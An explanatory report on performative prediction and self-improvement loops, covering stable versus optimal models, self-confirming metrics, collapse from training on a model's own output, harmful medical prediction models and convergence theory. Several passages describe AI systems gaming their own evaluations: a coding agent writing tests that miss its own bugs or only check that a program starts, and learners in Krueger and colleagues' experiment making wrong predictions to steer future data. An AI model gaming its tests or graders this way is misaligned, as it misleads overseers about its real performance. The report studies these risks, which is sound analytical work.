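# Performative feedback in self-improving AI and the reliability of its own evaluations

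## Predictions that change their own data, and AI systems that train on their own output

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs programs with little help, and developers now let some agents work on their own software. In a simple version, the agent edits part of its code, writes tests for the edit, runs them, and keeps the edit if they pass. Suppose the agent edits a function that reads dates but overlooks dates with two-digit years, so the new code mishandles them. It will probably leave those dates out of the tests too, because it is still overlooking them when it writes the tests. Every test then passes, the agent keeps the edit, and the next round starts from the faulty code.

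A self-improvement loop is a process in which a system's outputs help produce the data, labels, tests or graders used to make its next version. The difficulty this creates is older than AI. Publishing a forecast about people, and letting decisions depend on it, may change the outcome being forecast. Researchers call such predictions performative. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, traces the word to the "performative utterance" in the philosophy of language, a sentence such as "I promise" that does something by being spoken. The theory of performative prediction has exact terms for a model that shapes its own data, but it fits some self-improvement loops much better than others.

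### Forecasts that alter what they forecast

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard example of a bank that scores loan applicants. A high risk score leads the bank to charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. In an invented case, applicants would default 10% of the time at the ordinary rate and 16% of the time at the high one. If the model scores them at 16%, the bank charges the high rate and 16% of them default. The bank's records match the prediction exactly, but don't show that only 10% would have defaulted at the ordinary rate.

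Forecasts can also defeat themselves. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a navigation service that predicts a route will be clear, which leads drivers to switch to it and fill it up. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes both self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions in medicine. A model's forecast of death may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, while a forecast of readmission to hospital may prompt the follow-up care that prevents it.

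Self-fulfilling predictions are worse for anyone evaluating a model, because the error doesn't show up in the data. A self-negating prediction at least looks wrong, though sometimes unfairly, as when a readmission model scores badly because it helped prevent readmissions. The two effects can also occur together. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves bounds on how well a model generalises when its predictions affect the sample it learns from, the wider population, or both. In the paper's worst case, the predictions are self-fulfilling in the sample but self-negating in the population. For example, an app's existing users might behave as forecast while people who have yet to join do not.

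Economists worried about this long before computer scientists did. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that an authoritative forecast would always change the economy it described, so economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone. The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the phenomenon its best-known name in a 1948 essay, "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy", in which a rumour of insolvency ruins a sound bank. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered Morgenstern formally for prices, and Herbert Simon did so for elections.

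Their argument, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present it, starts with a published forecast ŷ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome R(ŷ) that follows its publication. The forecast comes true if ŷ = R(ŷ). Since R(0) cannot be below 0 and R(1) cannot be above 1, at least one forecast must come true if R is continuous. For example, a candidate might get 60% of the vote after a forecast of 50%, but lose a quarter of a percentage point for each point by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 60% would then produce 57.5% and be wrong, while a forecast of 58% would produce 58% and come true.

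So a correct public forecast can exist if the response to it has no jumps. Publishing it may still do no good, as with the borrowers at 16%.

Machine learning developed for decades without these ideas. Its usual formulation assumes that a model's predictions don't affect the source of its data. In work that first appeared in 2020, Perdomo and colleagues allowed the source to change in response to the predictions. Unlike in the economists' version, the model makes a separate prediction for each person, and people's recorded features can change as well as their outcomes, for instance when applicants change their behaviour to get a better score.

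### The framework in words and symbols

A model's parameters, θ, are the numbers that fix its behaviour. A data point z usually consists of features x and an outcome y to predict. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on z. The new element is the distribution map, D(θ), the rule that determines which data appear once the model with parameters θ is in use.

A model's performative risk is its expected loss on the data that its own use brings about:

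PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Here θ appears twice, once for the model under judgement and once for the source of the data. The decoupled performative risk separates the two roles. One model, θ, produces the data, and another, θ′, faces them:

DPR(θ, θ′) = E[ℓ(z; θ′)], with z drawn from D(θ).

A developer who tests a new model on records from the old model's time is measuring decoupled risk. Repeated risk minimization, or RRM, is the routine of fitting the best model to the data the last model produced, deploying it, and repeating:

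θₜ₊₁ = the θ′ that minimises DPR(θₜ, θ′).

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a biased coin. The feature x is +1 or −1, the model forecasts a probability of ½ + θx that y = 1, and the true probability is ½ + μx + εθx. Here μ is the part of the bias that exists without any model, and ε is how strongly the forecast influences the outcome. The loss is the squared error. In what follows, μ and ε are both 0.2 and x is +1 (the cases with x = −1 mirror these).

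A model with θ = 0 always forecasts 50%. When it is in use, the true frequency is 70% and its loss is 0.25. The best fit to the resulting data is θ = 0.2, which forecasts 70% and has a loss of 0.21 on those data. This loss is the decoupled risk, which a developer would see before launch. After launch, the new forecast raises the true frequency to 74%, and the loss falls to 0.194. The forecast matched the frequency before launch and is now four percentage points too low, but the model's score has improved because outcomes are easier to predict when their frequency is further from 50%.

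Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two sources of improvement learning and steering. In the example, learning lowered the loss from 0.25 to 0.21, and steering then lowered it to 0.194. Steering can also raise the loss. If the coin leans away from the forecast by the same amount, the frequency drops to 66% and the loss after launch is 0.226, higher than in the test before launch.

Under RRM with the original coin, θ goes from 0 to 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on towards 0.25, where retraining returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, though a stable model doesn't necessarily have the lowest performative risk.

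The theory assumes that two things stay fixed. The first is the map from model to data, so the same model must produce the same data whenever it is deployed. Self-improvement loops often fit this assumption poorly, because when a developer keeps old training data, the next dataset depends on the whole history of models. Theorists have extended the framework to cover some of these cases. The loss also stays fixed, so squared error has the same formula in round ten as in round one. The theory relies heavily on this, which is easy to overlook.

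### Four kinds of self-improvement loop

Researchers have begun to apply the framework directly to language models. In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) study a router, a component whose choices determine which responses a system samples. Those responses supply the training signal for the router's next update. Although the router writes no text itself, it has a distribution map in the strict sense because its choices change the distribution of its training data.

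In most loops of current interest, the model also writes something that is used to train or test it. The table lists what fills each role.

| The model produces | θ | D(θ) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | The language model's weights | The mix of human and model-written text in the next training set | Error in predicting the next word, by a fixed formula |
| Labels or rewards | The model's weights | Prompts and answers, with the labels or rewards the model attached | Disagreement with the label, or a low reward; fixed formula, model-written target |
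| Its own tests | Weights, plus the agent's code and instructions | The tasks the agent takes on | Share of tests failed; the tests depend on θ |
| Its own grader | Weights and instructions, including the grader's | The work the system submits for grading | A poor grade; the grader depends on θ |

When a model generates training text, the data change but the loss function does not, which is the situation the theory describes. Half of the next training set may come from the model, and the character of that set may change from round to round, but the loss is still the error in predicting the next word. A developer can therefore set aside a body of human writing at the start, measure every later version on it, and compare the results.

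Labels that a model writes for itself fit the formal definition used by Perdomo and colleagues, because the label y is part of the data point z and outcomes are allowed to respond to the model. But a self-written label records only what the model put down, whereas a borrower who defaults because of a high interest rate has really defaulted. If a model answers 54 to seven times eight and then labels the answer correct, it has no loss on that example. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) counts a process as self-improvement if it runs without continuous human supervision, and it allows the use of outside verifiers. A label that comes from running a program and comparing its output with a known answer is much harder for the model to influence than one it makes up.

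With self-written tests and graders, the measure moves too. What the loop reports is its self-score, the score it gives itself using data, tests or graders that it influences. Written as an expected loss, it is

S(θ) = E[ℓ_θ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

θ now appears in a third place, on the loss itself. Suppose version 1 of an agent passes 18 of its 20 tests, and version 2 writes 20 new tests and passes them all. The self-score has risen from 90% to 100%, which either better code or easier tests could explain. Running version 2 on the old tests would help distinguish the two. If it passes only 17 of them, the code has become slightly worse at what those tests covered, despite the higher self-score.

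If a system writes its own tests, performative risk becomes the failure rate on those tests. The original definitions still apply if z includes the test along with the task and the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and some of the mathematics may well carry over. But an agent can bring this risk to zero by writing tests that check only whether the program starts, which is pure steering in the terms of the coin example. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that performative prediction keeps every other part of the usual formulation of supervised learning. One of those parts is a loss that somebody chose because it measured what they cared about, and moving the tests into the data keeps the formula but gives up that choice.

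*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, makes nearly the same main distinction, between systems that improve against a fixed, external evaluator and systems that also change the criteria of improvement. Nearly all the papers are about the first kind, usually with an automatic signal and a person who audits the results. The survey finds few systems that rewrite their own definition of "better" without human review. It also finds that self-training works where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and degrades elsewhere. It covers the leading AI companies only through what they publish, so it may miss the most advanced loops, which are probably at those companies.

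### How far AI now takes part in building AI

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, with data up to May 2026, includes both a fixed measure and a moving one. The company gives each new version of Claude, its AI model, the same task of speeding up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The average speedup went from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. These two numbers are comparable because Claude wrote neither the goal nor the checks. The company also reports that Claude's success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude judge decides what counts as success on those tasks. The rise may well be real, and Anthropic says that its staff correct Claude less often than they used to, but the accuracy of the percentage depends on how reliable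 the judge is.

Something similar applies to the most widely quoted figure on the subject. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) set out to track how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. Reuters's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026) reports that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of that work and collaborates on more than 90%, but runs none of it with full autonomy. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, Claude investigated how staff and AI had carried them out, and a separate Claude grader rated the degree of automation. The 26% is therefore partly Claude's rating of its own work. The trend is more reliable than the level, since the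 share was under 1% in February and a grader with a steady bias would be unlikely to produce a rise of that size by itself.

An outside estimate is consistent with this but highly uncertain. The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of what the group had found most informative, so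 readers cannot inspect that evidence.

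## Why a stable result need not be a good one

Retraining took the coin model from θ = 0 to θ = 0.25 and stopped there. Stopping doesn't show that the model is as good as it can be. The difference between two definitions from Perdomo and colleagues explains why.

A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data it brings about. In the notation for decoupled risk, where the first model produces the data and the second faces them, this means

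DPR(θ_PS, θ_PS) ≤ DPR(θ_PS, θ′) for every θ′.

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all models, each judged on its own data:

DPR(θ_PO, θ_PO) ≤ DPR(θ′, θ′) for every θ′.

A model is stable if no other model performs better on the data that the stable model produces. It is optimal if no other model performs better when each is tested on the data it would itself produce. If models have no effect on the data, the two definitions are equivalent.

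Stability is much easier to check than optimality. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a check that requires no new deployment, which is to collect data while the current model is in use, fit the best model to those data, and see whether it does any better than the current one. Optimality also depends on the data that every other model would bring about, and records from the current model generally contain no information about those data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* says that finding the optimum means exploring the entire distribution map. A loop can therefore produce good evidence that its model is stable without producing any evidence that the model is optimal.

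### An optimum that is not stable, and a stable model that is the worst

Perdomo and colleagues give an example with an optimal model but no stable one. A model makes a single forecast θ between 0 and 1. The outcome is 1 if the forecast is below ½ and 0 if it is ½ or more, and the loss is the squared error. A forecast of 0 produces ones, so retraining changes the forecast to 1. That forecast produces zeros, so retraining changes it back to 0, and the cycle repeats forever. The optimal forecast is ½, with a loss of 0.25, since every other forecast is further from the outcome it causes. But a developer who deployed it would see only zeros, conclude that 0 was a perfect forecast, and switch to a model that has a loss of 1 once deployed.

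Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, constructed a case in which the only stable model is the worst one available. In a numerical version of their construction, θ lies between −10 and 10, the data are a single value z = 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. (The loss can be negative, and lower is better.) A model's performative risk is then −θ²/4, which is −25 at either end of the range and 0 at the stable model, θ = 0.

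The best fit to data z is θ = z, so each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75. Starting from 10, θ moves to 7.5, then 5.6, and on towards 0, which is the stable model. At the first step, the new model has a loss of −28.1 on the data at hand, against −25 for the old one, but once it is in use its loss rises to −14.1. In every round, the new model does better than the old one on the data available before launch, but worse once it is in use. Widening the range of θ can make the gap between the stable model and the best one arbitrarily large.

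Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie close together under certain conditions. The distance between them is at most 2L_zε/γ, where L_z is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data, ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves as the parameters change. The bound is useful when ε is small. In the example just given, the bound is 15, but every permitted model is within 10 of θ = 0, so the bound excludes none of them.

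### Lowering the loss by making the world easier to predict

The coin example is less extreme and more instructive about scores. Perdomo and colleagues derive three values of the parameter θ for it. The plain model, θ = μ, best fits the coin before any model has influenced it. The stable model is θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal one is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). They give only formulas, so the figures in the table are this report's own calculations, with μ and ε both 0.2 and x = +1 as before.

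| Model | θ | Forecast | Frequency once in use | Loss on its own data | Loss on the coin before any model acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 | 0.21 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 | 0.2125 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 | 0.2278 |

The optimal model does best and the plain one worst when each is tested on the data it brings about. The order reverses when they are tested on the original coin.

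A system can lower its measured loss by making the world easier to predict, even if its forecasts are inaccurate. The optimal model's forecast is almost seven percentage points too high, even after the forecast has shifted the coin's odds, and that error adds 0.0044 to its loss. But pushing the odds further from 50% lowers the unavoidable part of the loss from 0.1875 to 0.1789, which more than offsets the error.

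Ordinary retraining doesn't optimize for such gains. Each round treats the data as fixed, and in the coin example the process stops at θ = 0.25. If a developer deployed the optimal model, θ = 0.333, retraining would move away from it, because the best fit to the resulting data is θ = 0.267. A loop that launched many variants and kept whichever scored best after launch would instead tend towards 0.333.

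Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether a learning system would make worse predictions now to make its future targets easier to predict. Their starting point was a recommender system scored on how well it predicts clicks, which can raise its score by steering users towards more predictable behaviour. They built a toy task with two random targets, both averaging zero, so the right prediction for each was 0. However, a prediction above 0.5 for one target would reduce the other target's variance at the next step and so make future losses smaller. Plain gradient descent learned to predict 0. When the researchers added an outer loop that periodically replaced the worst-performing learners with copies of the best, the system often learned to make the wrong prediction that reduced future losses.

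Krueger and colleagues planted the incentive on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often such incentives arise in practice. It does show that selecting on results can bring out a behaviour that the same loss function had not produced before. The coding agent at the start of the report also selects on results when it decides which edits to keep. Krueger and colleagues tried to remedy the problem by moving learners between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked on the toy tasks but not in their simulation of news recommendation.

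### Self-confirming metrics

The coin's score favours the wrong model by the standard of the original coin, but unlike some self-scores, it still carries some information. A model that always forecasts 50% has a loss of 0.25 on its own data, which is clearly worse than the other three.

Let S(θ) be a self-score written as a loss, and let A(θ) be the model's loss on an external anchor, meaning evidence of performance that the loop can neither write nor alter. Given a pass mark s, the self-score is a self-confirming metric on a set of models the loop might produce if every model in the set has S(θ) ≤ s, but A(θ) is low for some and high for others. Passing then does not distinguish the good models from the bad. For example, the coding agent that overlooked two-digit years would have passed its own tests with or without the bug.

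The definition applies to a measure and a range of models. A very good model can have a self-confirming score, but the score is not a reason to believe that the model is good. An inflated score is not always self-confirming. If a grader adds ten points to every system's mark, better systems still get higher marks.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyzes the limiting case for language models, in which a model is trained only on its own output. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. With unlimited samples of the model's own output, those frequencies are the model's own probabilities, so every model is stable because retraining returns the model it started from.

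Suppose one model answers "Canberra" 95% of the time when asked for the capital of Australia and "Sydney" otherwise, while another answers "Sydney" 90% of the time and "Canberra" otherwise. A model's excess loss is its loss on data it generates minus the lowest loss any model could have on that data. This is zero for both models, but on an external anchor of correct answers, the loss is 0.05 for the first and 2.30 for the second. Excess loss is an extreme case of a self-confirming metric because it is zero for every model.

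Reporting the ordinary loss instead of the excess loss wouldn't help, because it would reward certainty. A model that always answered "Sydney" would have a loss of zero, the best possible score, on its own data.

Real loops have limited samples, so the model does change. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, proved that a Gaussian, or bell curve, repeatedly refitted to its own samples collapses to a single point. Collapse is slower with more samples. In one dimension, 100 rounds with 10 samples each shrink the standard deviation to about 6% of its original size on average, while 100 samples a round leave about 78%. As the curve narrows, its cross-entropy loss on its own samples improves because it gives them higher probability. At a sixteenth of the original width, the loss is 2.8 nats lower, although the model has lost nearly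 all the variety in its original training data.

Predictions of real outcomes can also be stable without being good. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that forecasters can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, however people respond to them. Predictions are calibrated when events happen as often as predicted, so that 30% of the events given a 30% chance happen. Perdomo also proved that, for yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, predictions that pass a sufficiently broad set of calibration checks are performatively stable. Yet these predictions can explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the highest performative risk available.

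If an event always happens with exactly the forecast probability, forecasts of 50% and 100% are both perfectly calibrated, but the first has a loss of 0.25 and the second has a loss of zero. A forecaster who publishes 50% therefore gets the worst possible score, and checking forecasts against outcomes will never reveal a mistake.

Game theorists described the same problem decades earlier. In a Nash equilibrium, each player does the best they can given their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) relaxes the second condition. Beliefs must still be correct about what happens when the players play as they do, but they may be wrong about what would happen if someone played differently. For example, a shopkeeper might never cut prices because of a false belief that a rival would start a price war. The shopkeeper then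 never sees any evidence against the belief, since only a price cut could produce it.

Fudenberg and Levine (2009) pointed out in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* that play may never escape a bad equilibrium of this kind. The shopkeeper's false belief leads to inaction, which produces no evidence against it, whereas a false belief that leads people to try a new policy is exposed when the policy fails. Similarly, a performatively stable model can be wrong about the data other models would have produced without generating evidence of the error. It can even be wrong about the data it does produce, which a self-confirming equilibrium doesn't allow. Stability requires only that the model fit those data best among the permitted models, and if all of them are too simple, even the best may fit badly.

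### Medical models that stay accurate while doing harm

The harm from such mistakes is clearest in medicine. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer, and decides to keep it for those a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have shorter lives, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is withholding it from the patients it was helping.

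Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 70% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast-growing tumours, and 50% of them survive six months if treated and 30% if not. The hospital used to treat everyone, so the model learned to forecast 70% survival for the slow-growing group and 50% for the fast-growing group. The hospital now treats only patients with a forecast above 60%, so survival in the fast-growing group falls to 30%, which is 20 more deaths within six months for every 100 such patients.

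The AUC is the usual measure of discrimination, or how well a model ranks patients. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half. It rises from 0.60 before deployment to 0.70 after, because using the model has pushed the survival rates of the high-forecast and low-forecast groups further apart.

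van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this is no fluke of the numbers. Suppose doctors reserve a treatment for patients with a good forecast, and the treatment harms nobody. Then the AUC cannot fall after deployment. If the hospital had treated nobody before, a rise is good news, because the patients with a good forecast are now doing better. If it had treated everybody, the same rise is bad news.

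The reverse can happen when doctors give an effective treatment to high-risk patients, such as cholesterol-lowering drugs to people likely to have a heart attack. The treatment narrows the gap in risk between these patients and the rest, which lowers the AUC, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC might withdraw a model that was saving lives. The proofs cover a simple setting, with two groups of patients and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one. In simulations of this setting, harmful models kept or improved their AUC, sometimes by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects. It is not known how common this is in real hospitals.

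A calibration check would have caught the problem in the example, since the model forecasts 50% survival for patients of whom only 30% now survive. But good calibration after deployment isn't reassuring. Suppose a model is calibrated on the historical records and still calibrated once doctors act on it. Each group's survival rate matches the same forecast both times, so it hasn't changed. Either doctors treat that group as they did before, or the change in treatment makes no difference to its survival rate. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions.

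Their theorem concerns a model that stays the same, and retraining removes the warning. A model refitted after deployment would forecast survival rates of 70% and 30%. The hospital would go on withholding radiotherapy from the same patients, and survival would match the forecasts. The new model would be calibrated and performatively stable, but the extra deaths would continue. Only a comparison with the period before the first deployment, or with patients whose doctors don't use the model, would reveal them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the second comparison, through a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

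### Three tests for a result that a loop settles on

The result of a self-improvement loop deserves trust if the loop actually reaches it, it doesn't depend on the starting model, and it does well on an external anchor. All three conditions are needed because the examples so far fail different ones.

Retraining may never reach a stable result. The forecast that flips between 0 and 1 fails this test because retraining never settles. But this is probably the easiest test to pass, especially for a developer who can mix models. Farina and Perdomo (2026) proved in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that any no-regret algorithm converges to a stable mixture of models, with no assumption about how the population responds. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average loss ends up no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. Even the flipping forecast has a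 mixture that is very nearly stable. If the developer chooses at random between a forecast of ½ and one just below it, half the outcomes are ones and half are zeros, and no fixed forecast does noticeably better on them. Because stability is so widely achievable, a stable result is weak evidence of a good one.

**The result does not depend on the starting model.** A model trained only on its own output fails this test, because the Canberra model and the Sydney model both stay where they are. The hospital can fail it too. If its cut-off were 45% instead of 60%, starting forecasts of 70% and 50% would lead it to keep treating everyone, while starting forecasts of 70% and 30% would lead it to withhold treatment from the second group. In both cases, the outcomes would match the forecasts. A practical check is to run the loop from several different starting models. Disagreement between the runs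 is a clear sign that the data from any one of them cannot show which is better.

Retraining runs can all agree on a bad model. In the construction by Miller and colleagues, retraining leads from every starting model to the same stable one, which is the worst available. The loop's own data won't show this, so someone has to measure the model's performance on evidence that the loop didn't produce, as the trial with randomly chosen caregivers would.

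A good reply to this argument is that the original coin no longer exists. Perdomo and colleagues present stability as calibration to the outcomes that follow from acting on a prediction, not to past outcomes. If the outcome really changes, the prediction should be judged against the new outcome. If a coin now lands heads 75% of the time, a forecast of 70% is wrong, however well it fitted before. By this standard the stable model is the best of the three in the table, because it is the only one that forecasts the frequency it brings about. A system may also be meant to change the data. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions and, if it works, makes its own predictions false.

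The reply is right about accuracy, so the world before deployment isn't automatically the right anchor. But accuracy may not matter most. The retrained hospital model is accurate about the world after deployment, and the hospital should still judge it by how many patients survive. The reply also applies only where the outcome has changed, as it has for the bank's borrowers. If a model trains on its own wrong answer that Sydney is the capital of Australia, only its training data changes, and the answer is still wrong.

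## When repeated retraining settles down

Each round of retraining cut the coin model's distance from its stable value to a fifth of what it had been, from 0.25 to 0.05, then 0.01 and so on. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining always shrinks the gap at a steady rate like this if the loss has the right shape and the data respond weakly enough to the model. Under those conditions there is only one stable model, and retraining reaches it from any starting point. A loop that meets them therefore passes two of the three tests for a trustworthy result before anyone has run it. Few AI loops do, though, and much of the later theoretical work is about which of these results hold without the conditions.

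### What the theorem assumes

Two of the conditions concern the loss. A loss is γ-strongly convex if, as a function of the parameters, it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount:

ℓ(z; θ) ≥ ℓ(z; θ′) + ∇ℓ(z; θ′)·(θ − θ′) + (γ/2)‖θ − θ′‖², for all θ, θ′ and z.

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. The first two terms on the right describe a flat surface that touches the loss at θ′, and the last term is the least the loss must rise above that surface. A loss like this has a single lowest point, and its slope steepens by at least γ for each unit of distance from that point.

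A loss is β-jointly smooth if its gradient changes by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters or in the data. This excludes kinks, where the gradient jumps. For the coin's squared error, γ and β are both 2.

The remaining condition concerns the distribution map. It is ε-sensitive if

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖, for all θ and θ′.

W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance. If two distributions are pictured as heaps of earth, it is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it moves. Raising the coin's θ by 0.1 changes 2% of the outcomes from 0 to 1 when x = +1, and 2% from 1 to 0 when x = −1. In total, 2% of the probability moves a distance of 1, so W₁ is 0.02 and ε is 0.02/0.1 = 0.2.

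Let G(θ) be the model that comes from retraining on the data θ produces, and let ρ = εβ/γ. The theorem is that

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − θ′‖,

and that if ρ is below 1, RRM converges to a unique stable model, with at most ρᵗ of the original distance left after t rounds. For the coin, ρ is 0.2 × 2/2 = 0.2, which is exactly the rate at which its gap closed. Sensitivity measures only the size of the response. If the coin leaned away from the forecast by the same amount, θ would go to 0.2, 0.16, 0.168 and on towards 0.1667, overshooting each time but closing the gap just as fast.

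### Why one round brings two models closer together

The proof compares two models, θ and θ′, and the models G(θ) and G(θ′) that retraining makes from them.

1. G(θ′) is the best fit to D(θ′), so the average loss on D(θ′) is flat at that point. (If the best fit lies at the edge of the permitted range the slope may not be zero, but an inequality does the same job.)
2. The average loss on D(θ) need not be flat there. But D(θ) and D(θ′) are at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ apart, and the gradient changes by at most β per unit of movement in the data, so the slope is at most εβ‖θ − θ′‖.
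3. The best fit to D(θ) is G(θ). By strong convexity, the slope at G(θ′) is therefore at least γ‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖.
4. Putting the last two steps together gives γ‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ εβ‖θ − θ′‖, and dividing by γ gives the theorem.

By the Banach fixed-point theorem, a map that shrinks every distance by a fixed factor has exactly one fixed point, which here is the stable model. Curvature in the loss reduces the distance between retrained models, while the shift in the data increases it, and ρ is the ratio of these two effects.

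The number of rounds needed depends heavily on ρ. Starting 0.25 away from the stable value, the coin takes four rounds to come within 0.001 of it, but a loop with ρ = 0.99 could take 550. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proved that no better general bound exists for plain retraining, because some problems do converge this slowly. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* points out that retraining reaches the stable model only in the limit of infinitely many rounds, so in practice people stop when the updates fall below some threshold. With ρ = 0.99, an update of 0.001 can still leave the model about 0.1 from the stable one.

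The theorem also assumes unlimited data and an exact best fit in each round. Perdomo and colleagues proved a version for finite samples, but it requires ρ below ½ and a sample size that grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. They also proved a version for developers who take one gradient step per round instead of retraining fully.

In a simulation with 18,357 records from a real credit dataset, loan applicants could alter three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines. Retraining converged in a few rounds when the applicants responded weekly to the model and diverged when they responded strongly. Gradient steps also converged at low sensitivities, even though none of the settings met the theorem's condition for them. So a loop that violates the conditions may still settle, and not every loop breaks down at ρ = 1.

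Conformal prediction puts intervals around predictions so that the intervals contain the outcome with a chosen frequency. According to *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026), the ratio that governs convergence also determines whether this guarantee is achievable on the data that repeated retraining eventually produces.

Retraining can meet all these conditions and still settle on a bad model. In the construction by Miller and colleagues, it leads to the worst model available. There, γ and β are both 1 and ε is 0.75, which puts ρ at 0.75, comfortably below 1.

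The guarantee about a stable model's quality is the earlier bound of 2L_zε/γ on its distance from the optimal model. This bound doesn't require ρ below 1. In the coin example, restricting θ to values between 0 and ½ keeps every forecast a valid probability and makes L_z, the limit on how fast the loss changes with the data, equal to 1. The bound is then 0.2, and the actual distance, from 0.25 to 0.333, is 0.083.

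### How retraining fails

Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is missing. In the example where the forecast alternates between 0 and 1 forever, the loss is well-behaved, but the data change abruptly. Moving the forecast from 0.499 to 0.5 changes the outcome from 1 to 0, which is 1,000 times the change in the forecast. Starting from 0.4999 raises the ratio to 10,000, and it keeps growing as the starting point gets closer to 0.5, so no finite ε can bound it.

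The need for strong convexity is less obvious, because in ordinary machine learning more curvature usually means faster training, but a merely convex loss still leads to a best model eventually. Suppose the loss is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome y is 0.01θ. Deploying θ = 0.5 produces y = 0.005. For any positive y the best fit is θ = −1, which produces y = −0.01, for which the best fit is θ = 1. Retraining then alternates between 1 and −1 forever, even though θ = 0 is stable and y barely depends on the model. Without curvature, even a tiny slope in the loss moves the best fit to an endpoint. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example for a loss with a kink.

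Strong feedback can keep retraining from converging, even with squared error. Let the outcome be 1 + εθ when the forecast is θ. If ε is 1, no stable forecast exists, because the outcome is always one more than the forecast. If ε is 2, a forecast of −1 is stable, but retraining from 0 gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, moving further from −1 each time.

An obvious remedy is to add curvature to the loss by penalising large parameters. Perdomo and colleagues suggest this for losses that are convex but not strongly convex. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, warn that a penalty heavy enough to bring ρ below 1 may eliminate the meaningful stable points. In the example with ε = 2, adding 3θ² to the loss makes retraining converge, and each round halves the remaining gap. But it converges to a forecast of ½, which leads to an outcome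 of 2, whereas the original stable forecast of −1 was exactly right. A developer who watched only the size of the updates would think the penalty had fixed the problem.

### When no method can find a stable model efficiently

At least one stable model exists if the loss is continuous and convex, the parameters lie in a closed and bounded range, and the data change without jumps as the model changes. This is true however strongly the data respond. Retraining may not find a stable model, and Anagnostides and colleagues showed that, in general, cleverer methods are unlikely to find one.

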